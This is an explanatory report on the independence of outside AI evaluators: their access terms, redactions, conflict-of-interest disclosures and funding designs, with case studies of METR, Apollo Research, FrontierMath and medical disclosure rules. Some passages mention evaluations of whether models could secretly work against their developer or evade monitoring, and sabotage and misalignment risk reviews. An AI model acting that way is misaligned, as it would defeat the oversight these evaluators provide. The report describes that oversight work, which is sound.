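Even if the company lets the evaluator choose the methods, it may have chosen a question that avoids its weak points. A good report therefore explains who proposed the topic and whether the evaluator wanted to study anything else. The company may also change the question during the evaluation, once it can see what the results are likely to be.

"Deep access" is too vague to be useful. Readers need to know which models, records and staff the evaluator could reach, when it could reach them, and any requests the company refused. An evaluator who first sees a model a week before its release has little chance of influencing the release decision, and may learn nothing about how the company has been using the model internally. Access alone is also not enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman,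 head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

Even an evaluator that takes no fee may need the company's computing credits or access to its next model. If the company can end the arrangement at any time without giving a reason, the evaluator risks losing these whenever it criticises the company. A notice period or a guaranteed right to publish completed work would reduce that risk. Losing access matters less to an evaluator with other work. Shlegeris writes that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them.

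A company with a veto can stop a report altogether, and one with the right to redact all non-public information can remove nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company. Better terms list the permitted reasons for a redaction, set a deadline for requesting one, and limit how long the company can delay publication. If a company can hold back a report for three months and releases a new model every two months, the public will always be reading about a model that the company has already replaced.

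Readers can allow for a gap in a report only if they know about it. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to take his word for that, but they know what to ask OpenAI for. METR also reviews companies' redactions to their own reports. In March 2026 it read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons Anthropic gave for them.

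An evaluator may need to speak after its report is published. A broad confidentiality agreement could prevent it from correcting a company that misquotes the report, answering a lawmaker's questions, or revealing that the company never made a promised fix.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, gives a standard for judging these terms. Its more than 100 signatories want embedded evaluators to have:

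- full editorial control, no significant other business with the company and no contingent payment;
- colleagues from other evaluation organisations, with different expertise and the freedom to disclose disagreements;
- the right to publish findings and evidence, and a direct line to the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding;
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

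The letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, within a time limit. The intellectual property exception could be very large at a company whose main asset is its research methods. Several signatories work for evaluators, including METR, Transluce and FAR.AI, and would benefit from better access. Many others are academics with less to gain.

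### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But in October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its unnamed sources said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees observe evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

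Either measure could make an evaluation less informative. An engineer is less likely to admit a mistake while a colleague is listening, which is presumably why the September letter asks for one-to-one conversations. An evaluator confined to one company cannot compare that company with others and becomes more dependent on it. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so any such ban must apply to individual staff rather than whole organisations.

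Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun working with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. OpenAI's agreements cover particular tasks, including one on a reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

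| Arrangement | Task | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks and publish the results | Six staff, with company equipment and workspace | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Red-team new models, assess alignment and test safeguards | Embedded staff, with less access than METR | Accenture has more limited publication rights than METR |
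| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Can ask for redactions and delays; must confirm some employee statements before Apollo publishes them |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
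| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | An assessment within an agreed scope | Resources that the assessment requires | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR has the broadest access at Anthropic. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR's team can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks.

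Accenture's position is more awkward. On the day of the September letter, Anthropic announced that Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said neither existed yet.

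Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That relationship appears to break the letter's first condition. It also makes "third-party" a doubtful description under the ISO/IEC definitions, which exclude assessors with a user's interest in the product. Accenture has reason to find flaws in a tool that its own engineers use. But it also has reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and a harsh public report could alarm any clients for whom it has built systems with Claude. In its own criteria for independence, Anthropic warns against financial or operational dependence on the company under evaluation. Accenture has many other clients, so it may meet the financial part of that test more easily than the operational part.

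Apollo's terms with OpenAI place an unusual restriction on what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and faulty memories. However, some problems leave no record except what employees remember, and OpenAI decides whether to confirm those.

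Apollo's terms for redactions are better than many. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments at OpenAI, but only within the selected training run. Finding that this run went well would not show that the others did. The largest run is a sensible place to start because it probably has the most influence on the model.

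Goodfire's work is harder to describe as an evaluation. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve the model, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is closer to supplementation than to confirmation. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, and cites a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's interest in buying the company for more than $5 billion.

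Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but argues that the agreements fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give evaluators the same level of access as employees. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Anthropic describes the Accord as committing companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which is much easier than giving them the same access as employees.

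### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is a good case for judging these terms because METR disclosed many of them. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

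Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did the work. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with their combined time equal to about two and a half full-time posts. They interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, and METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job at Anthropic.

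Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. In Shlegeris's terms, this was mostly evidence analysis. METR did not take everything it heard at face value. Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, and METR treated this as very loose evidence.

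Midway through the investigation, Anthropic also dropped a check METR had planned of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding, and it may have had an innocent reason. But the episode shows that a company can withdraw a question after the work has begun, and readers know about it only because METR was able to report it.

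Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow future progress. The company under evaluation therefore has a fuller version of the case than anyone who relies on the report.

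The missing evidence matters because the published evidence supports a wide range of answers. METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and finds that scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable methods give results from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. METR's overall estimate of about two therefore rests partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

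Other experts might have read that evidence differently. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. METR's team was not unanimous on the final estimate, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

| METR's finding | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The scores of released models, but not those of models that remain internal |
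| Faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration | Very little without Anthropic's confidential figures |
| AI probably accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Almost nothing, since this is a judgement based partly on redacted evidence |
| An indicator in Anthropic's private August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 | The wording of the public report, but not the private figures behind the calculation |

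In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains why the internal models matter. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. The scores of the unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. METR was allowed to include those scores in its analysis, so the redactions did not remove all the new information. If Anthropic later releases some of the models, other researchers can test them and check the scores.

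The comparison between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report may be the most useful result for readers. According to Brinsa, the public version described AI's benefit as large but less than a doubling of research speed. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with access to both versions could have made the comparison, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it.

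An evaluation on weaker terms can produce a report with fewer redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October under an older agreement, covers another part of the August report. Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it, and removed nothing. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, so they knew far fewer secrets than the team that spent eleven weeks at the company. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence, since an evaluator who sees more may also have more redacted.

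AP (2026) called METR "an independent monitoring group" in its story about the November report. That is fair as a description of METR's control over its conclusions, but readers might not guess from it that Anthropic had chosen METR, could refuse its requests for information and could remove evidence from the report.

### The dispute over METR's role at Anthropic

Some critics think METR shouldn't have this role at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can take back whatever authority it grants.

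Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would usually have to withdraw from an audit after living with or dating someone at the client. Gyges argues that under the same rule, METR would probably have to stop evaluating Anthropic. METR could partly answer this objection by keeping staff with close personal ties off the relevant work. It would have more trouble dealing with a friendly atmosphere in which nobody has an individual conflict but everyone expects to meet at the same parties.

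The objection about staffing is partly about scope. Six people can investigate a few questions well, as the November report shows, but they can't watch a company that trains and uses many models at once. The shortage of qualified staff may be a bigger constraint than money. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months.

Gyges's third objection is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot make them leave. METR can publish criticism but cannot order Anthropic or OpenAI to change anything. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its live monitoring system, and that METR has not verified this. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

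Gyges wrote in mid-September, before Anthropic announced its terms and before the November reports, which are the best evidence for the opposing view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That was an unwelcome finding for a company about to list on the stock market. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

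METR's review in May had also been critical. METR published both the original review and a version updated for the changes Anthropic planned to make, so readers could see what Anthropic's report had looked like before the criticism. These cases show that METR can publish serious criticism of Anthropic and keep working with it, but not what METR might have found with the information Anthropic refused to provide or the computing check it cancelled.

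Anthropic's main defence of the redactions is that it has real secrets to protect. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster. Helping other developers move faster would worry people who think AI is already advancing too quickly, as well as Anthropic's shareholders, and an outsider cannot tell how much each concern influenced a particular redaction. One of Reuters' sources, who knew about past dealings with the companies, said that the information a company most wants to keep secret is sometimes what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

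Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that secrecy may do more harm in AI than in other kinds of inspection. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An investor can accept an accountant's signature without seeing every invoice because accountants follow shared rules. AI evaluators have no shared rules, so other researchers need to see the evidence to develop such rules.

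No law required Anthropic to give METR access, and a company that expected harsher terms might have refused. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. That is reasonable for a voluntary arrangement in its first few months, but less reassuring as a permanent system, because the company can demand more redactions whenever it has more to hide. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, so that lawmakers could examine the redacted evidence without the company's consent.

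## Writing and reading a conflict-of-interest disclosure

METR disclosed in its November assessment that a team member had turned down a job at Anthropic, and it explained how it had handled the conflict. Bot Mutiny reports that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. No tax return or funding page would have revealed the job talks. Many ties become known only if the evaluator reports them, so it matters what a disclosure has to include.

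### What a useful disclosure contains

A reader needs to know who has the tie, what it is, how large it is, when it existed and what the evaluator did about it. "Some of our staff have links to the AI industry" is too vague on every point. METR's disclosure about the job offer is much better because it identifies the company, the kind of tie, the outcome and the remedy. The timing also matters because an evaluator who is still negotiating an offer, even one she later declines, may have a lot to gain from a friendly report, while one who turned down an offer a year earlier has little.

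A financial disclosure is usually most informative when it gives a payment as a share of the evaluator's income. A £50,000 fee is trivial to a large consultancy but could keep a small nonprofit running. Transluce, which publishes such shares, also promises to state in each evaluation whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have funded it. Evaluators need not be embarrassed about an ordinary fee. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, and readers who know the amount can judge whether a fee is ordinary.

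One remedy for a conflict is recusal, which means removing the person from the work or decision the conflict affects. Transluce recuses anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. Interests held through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant also count. For lesser conflicts, Transluce may instead give the person's work extra scrutiny. METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose any remaining ones in its reports.

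METR judges conflicts of interest by whether they would reduce a reasonable outsider's trust. This works better than asking evaluators whether they feel biased, since people tend to underestimate their own bias. Discussing a job with the company under evaluation would clearly reduce that trust. But METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and people who work among AI researchers every day may find some ties more normal than an outsider would.

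A disclosure can be short if it shows how the author's interest relates to the subject. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises a loophole in the White House Accord. A note above the article explains that Desai runs Schellman, which provides "the accredited AI assurance services this piece discusses", so readers know before they start that her firm sells what she is writing about. The note would be better if it included how much of Schellman's income comes from AI, but most opinion articles by vendors disclose far less.

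### Medicine's rules and its public register

Medical journals have asked authors about their financial ties since the 1980s. Many now use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Authors list all support for the work itself, however old, and other relevant ties from the previous 36 months, including grants, consulting fees, shares, patents and board seats. They name each organisation and say whether it paid them or their employer. The form does not require amounts. This is a serious gap, because a free lunch and a six-figure consulting contract can look much the same.

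The ICMJE also expects authors to describe the sponsor's role in designing the study, analysing the data, writing the paper and deciding to publish it. With the same disclosure in an AI evaluation, readers would know whether the developer proposed the tests or read a draft.

Other institutions go further on particular points. The journal PNAS requires disclosure of ties from the previous 48 months. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines together, count a tie as a conflict if the company's product competes with one in the guideline. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) covers perceived as well as real conflicts, and applies to the design, conduct and reporting of research.

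All these rules depend on people honestly disclosing their own conflicts. The United States therefore also makes drug and device manufacturers report what they pay doctors, and since 2014 it has published the payments in a searchable register called Open Payments. In 2018 The New York Times and ProPublica used such records to show that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of a leading cancer hospital, had left millions of dollars in industry payments out of dozens of research articles, and he resigned within days.

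AI has no register like Open Payments, so a reader who suspects that an evaluator has left something out of a disclosure must search scattered records. If AI companies had to publish their payments, computing credits and share grants to evaluators, the evaluators would have a strong reason to disclose them first. Such a register would still miss negotiations over jobs, which Open Payments does not record either.

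### AEF-1 clause by clause

AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, is the closest thing AI evaluation has to the ICMJE form. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can complete and attach to a report. Bak-Coleman examines the standard's conflict-of-interest clauses in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which he wrote after people involved in the forum answered his earlier criticism by pointing him to AEF-1.

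| Subject | What AEF-1 requires | What Bak-Coleman thinks is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Control (clause 2.2) | The developer did not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | A ban on control by the developer's competitors |
| Policy (2.3) | The evaluator publishes and follows a conflict of interest policy | |
| General disclosure (2.4) | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Specific questions about relatives, donors' shares and future access |
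| Equity (2.4, item 3) | The evaluator discloses competitors' equity stakes in it | |
| Employment (2.4, item 5) | The evaluator answers whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |

The employment question is the clearest weakness. Someone who left OpenAI last week, or who has a job offer from OpenAI, can truthfully answer "no". Bak-Coleman points out that METR answered "no" to this question in its November report even though one evaluator had been in job talks with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks in the same report, so readers were not misled, but the question did not require it to. Another organization could complete the checklist correctly and leave such talks out.

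His other two examples concern past work. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited for work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI among others. His former job does not appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour in conversations about mental health. Bak-Coleman presents no evidence that either man's history changed a finding, and both probably knew more about the subject because of it. With a look-back period, the reports would simply have disclosed that history.

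A look-back period would only require former employees to state where they worked and when. Evaluators might object that it would cover half the field, but it would not exclude those people. Staff biographies are not a substitute for this disclosure. Bak-Coleman quotes the online biography of the head of Guidelight, another organisation in the field, which lists past roles at OpenAI and the funder Longview Philanthropy without dates.

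Bak-Coleman is right that the text leaves a loophole for competitors. Clause 2.2 would allow Anthropic to control an evaluator of OpenAI. His example, Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, which is working inside OpenAI, is less serious. The investment is a minority stake as far as outsiders know, and investing in a company is different from controlling it. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. OpenAI and its competitors could close the loophole in their contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum has already partly addressed it in its September letter, which opposes ownership or governance of embedded evaluators by any frontier AI company.

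Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with relatives by imagining an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister before he starts work. No specific question in the checklist would reveal this. Transluce's recusal rule, which it wrote to be consistent with AEF-1, would not cover it either unless the sister were his dependant. Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025) is stricter. It bars employees of the US national laboratory from playing a substantial part in certain research partnerships if they know that they or a "near relative" have a significant interest at stake, and most people would count a sister as a near relative.

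The evaluator Bak-Coleman describes also receives money from a charity whose founder invested in the developer. He objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, so a duty to disclose every stake would be hard to meet. The evaluator could still ask its major donors about their stakes and publicly name those that refused to answer.

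All of these conflicts arguably fall under the general duty in clause 2.4 to disclose anything relevant. An evaluator who hid a job offer would violate the spirit of AEF-1 and probably its wording. But people who fill in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, which is why medical journals replaced open-ended requests with lists. The forum could deal with most of the criticism by adding questions about any work for the developer or a competitor in the past three years, any talks about a job since the evaluation began, any close relative with shares or a job there, and any major donor with a known stake.

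The prospect of future access is harder to address, because a disclosure form can't stop an evaluator from hoping that the company will invite it back. METR's admission that criticising redactions could affect its access doesn't remove this pressure, but it helps readers decide which parts of a report to read most carefully.

Bak-Coleman also mocks the length of AEF-1, which runs to about 19 pages, while the ICMJE's policy on conflicts is about one. The comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. His stronger complaint is that AEF-1's 39 references include almost nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest outside AI. Medicine had already found and fixed several of the problems he identified.

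### FrontierMath and the contract that forbade disclosure

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. Epoch AI kept most of the problems secret, and the best models at the time solved about 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

That same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. In January 2025 an anonymous user of the online forum LessWrong pointed out the change and wrote that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. It then emerged that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, which its competitors could not.

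Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the organisation had made a mistake and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the partnership. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

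OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that it broke this promise. Epoch AI also withheld the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could check OpenAI's results. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by using the test to choose between versions of a model. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and probably used less computing power, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems. The lower score is therefore not a sign of cheating, but the earlier secrecy made people more likely to suspect it.

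Epoch AI promised to be open with contributors about funding and access in future projects, and it published an account of what OpenAI owned and had access to. The line it had added in December named the funder but omitted the two most important facts, that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers. An evaluator can avoid this problem by refusing any contract that stops it from naming its funder, because even an honest evaluator can't write an honest disclosure under those terms.

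### Advisers who exaggerate after disclosing

Disclosure may itself have unwelcome effects. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Before guessing, they received a suggestion from an adviser who could examine the jar up close.

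Some advisers earned more when their guesser's estimate was accurate. Others earned more when the estimate was high, and the researchers told only half of the guessers with these advisers about that incentive.

| How advisers earned money | Average suggestion | Average guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
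| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off. Advisers with a conflict exaggerated more when they knew that the guessers had been warned, raising their suggestions by $4.00. The guessers discounted the advice by only $2.67 more, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher.

The researchers suggest that advisers may have exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount the advice. They may also have felt that exaggerating was fair once the guesser had been warned. A vendor could similarly justify exaggerating on the grounds that everyone knows it is selling something. The effect may be weaker in AI evaluation, because an evaluator who publishes her methods and data has less freedom to exaggerate than an adviser who only names a number, and she also has a reputation to protect. The guessers' problem carries over more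 directly, since knowing that an evaluator has a conflict doesn't tell a reader how much to adjust for it.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would seem like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. This problem hardly affects the reader of a published report, but it might affect a bank's head of security who is meeting a friendly vendor in person. She can protect herself by getting the disclosure in writing and deciding after the vendor has left.

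The most encouraging evidence comes from *Nothing to Declare* (2014), in which Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest before they gave any advice. Those who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down. This could be the best argument for a demanding version of AEF-1. An evaluator who knows that the next report will mention her talks about a job may postpone them until the evaluation is over, and her employer may turn down a donation that would look bad in the report.

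### How much readers should discount

Medicine has the best evidence on how funding is related to findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For example, if 40 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 51 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

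The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of research quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Their more favorable results may come from choices that these checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. Manufacturers may also sponsor studies mainly when they already expect a product to work, in which case some of the difference would be legitimate. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with the studies' own results, which is harder to explain innocently.

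This suggests that a reader should compare an evaluator's summary with its data and ask which tests are missing. It doesn't justify ignoring sponsored work, since the typical difference was moderate. It also doesn't show how large the difference is in AI, where nobody has compared enough paid and unpaid evaluations of the same models.

Readers may discount research because of who funded it, even when the work is rigorous. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that doctors would prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named a drug company as the funder instead of the US government's National Institutes of Health. The doctors penalised rigorous company trials as much as sloppy ones. Readers could likewise discount the work of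 a careful evaluator that discloses its funding more than that of a careless one that discloses nothing.

Some readers barely react to disclosures. John and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which some reviewers saw authors' conflict of interest statements and others did not. Across 1,480 manuscripts, the statements had no significant effect on how reviewers rated the papers. Most of the reviewers were experts, but the statements did not show how a particular tie might have affected a particular result. An AI evaluator could do this by naming the finding that each conflict is most likely to affect.

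### What AI evaluation reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) examined existing AI evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, including the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their access to the model. It also found that most regulations and frameworks gave little guidance on reporting this context. It proposed a standard card to accompany each report, covering the evaluators' identity, the scope and methods of the evaluation, the resources available, the integrity of the process and any review of the work.

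AEF-1 appeared later the same year, and METR has since attached the AEF-1 checklist to major reports. A completed checklist makes gaps easier to spot, as Bak-Coleman did by comparing one with a researcher's employment history. METR's use of the checklist does not show that most evaluators now disclose their conflicts. If a report doesn't mention conflicts, a reader cannot tell whether the evaluator had nothing to disclose or never asked its staff, so a statement such as "We asked all seven evaluators and their answers were no" is far more useful than no statement.

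### A model disclosure

The following disclosure is for Larkfield, an invented nonprofit that tested whether a model from Northgate, an invented developer, could help someone break into computer networks. The conflicts most likely to affect the findings come first.

> Northgate chose Larkfield and paid us a fixed fee of £180,000 (9% of our 2026 income), which did not depend on the findings. It also gave us free use of the model, worth about £60,000. We have done no other work for Northgate since January 2023. We hope to test its next model, and Northgate is free to refuse. This could have influenced our decision to rate the main risk "moderate", so we publish the scores behind that rating and the reasons why one of our five evaluators preferred "high". One evaluator discussed a job with Northgate from 3 to 20 June 2026, during the tests. He told us on 4 June and stopped work on the project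 that day. A colleague rescored the 40 test runs he had already marked and changed two scores, both towards higher risk. We also asked everyone on the project about past jobs, shares and relatives, covering the past three years. One evaluator worked for Northgate until March 2025. She sold her shares before the project began and did not test the safeguards she had helped to build. Another evaluator's brother works in Northgate's sales department. The evaluator stayed on the project, and a colleague checked his conclusions. Orrin, which competes with Northgate, paid us £240,000 (12% of our income) for a separate evaluation in 2026. Orrin did not see this report before publication. A donor who gave us £300,000 in 2026 (15% of our income) owns shares in Northgate and declined to tell us how many. Two smaller donors did not answer our question about shares. Northgate proposed two of the six tests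 and had ten days to read a draft of this report. It corrected one factual error and removed one paragraph about its network, which did not affect our conclusions.

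## Choosing who appoints and pays the evaluator

Larkfield disclosed that Northgate chose and paid its evaluator, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. Removing it requires someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, pay it, or both. Who chooses the evaluator matters as much as who pays it, because a developer that pays an evaluator someone else chose has less to offer in return for a favorable report.

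| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator | Main conflict | Cost and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment with safeguards | Developer | Developer | An oversight board, if one exists | Evaluator wants to be hired again | Quick to start; uses existing evaluators |
| Philanthropy | Evaluator and developer agree | Donors | Donors and readers | Evaluator may try to please donors | Depends on donations; developers still supply access |
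| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The fund | Developers may steer the fund | Perhaps $10–50 million from each large company |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through a fee | The clearinghouse | Political pressure; developers may stay out | Needs several evaluators able to do the same job |
| Government evaluator | Government | Taxpayers | Legislators and courts | Government also promotes and buys AI | £66 million a year for the UK institute; hard to match company pay |
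| Insurer | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer, when claims arrive | Little interest in losses it doesn't cover | Few past claims to learn from |
| Licensed private verifier | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Licensing agency | Verifiers compete to please developers | Agency costs as well as fees |

Direct payment, philanthropy and government evaluation already exist for frontier models. The other four are mostly proposals.

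### Direct payment with safeguards

Direct payment needs no new institution, but it leaves the conflict of interest in place, so safeguards have to limit its effects. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author Miles Brundage works at the auditing research nonprofit AVERI, has one of the fullest lists of these safeguards.

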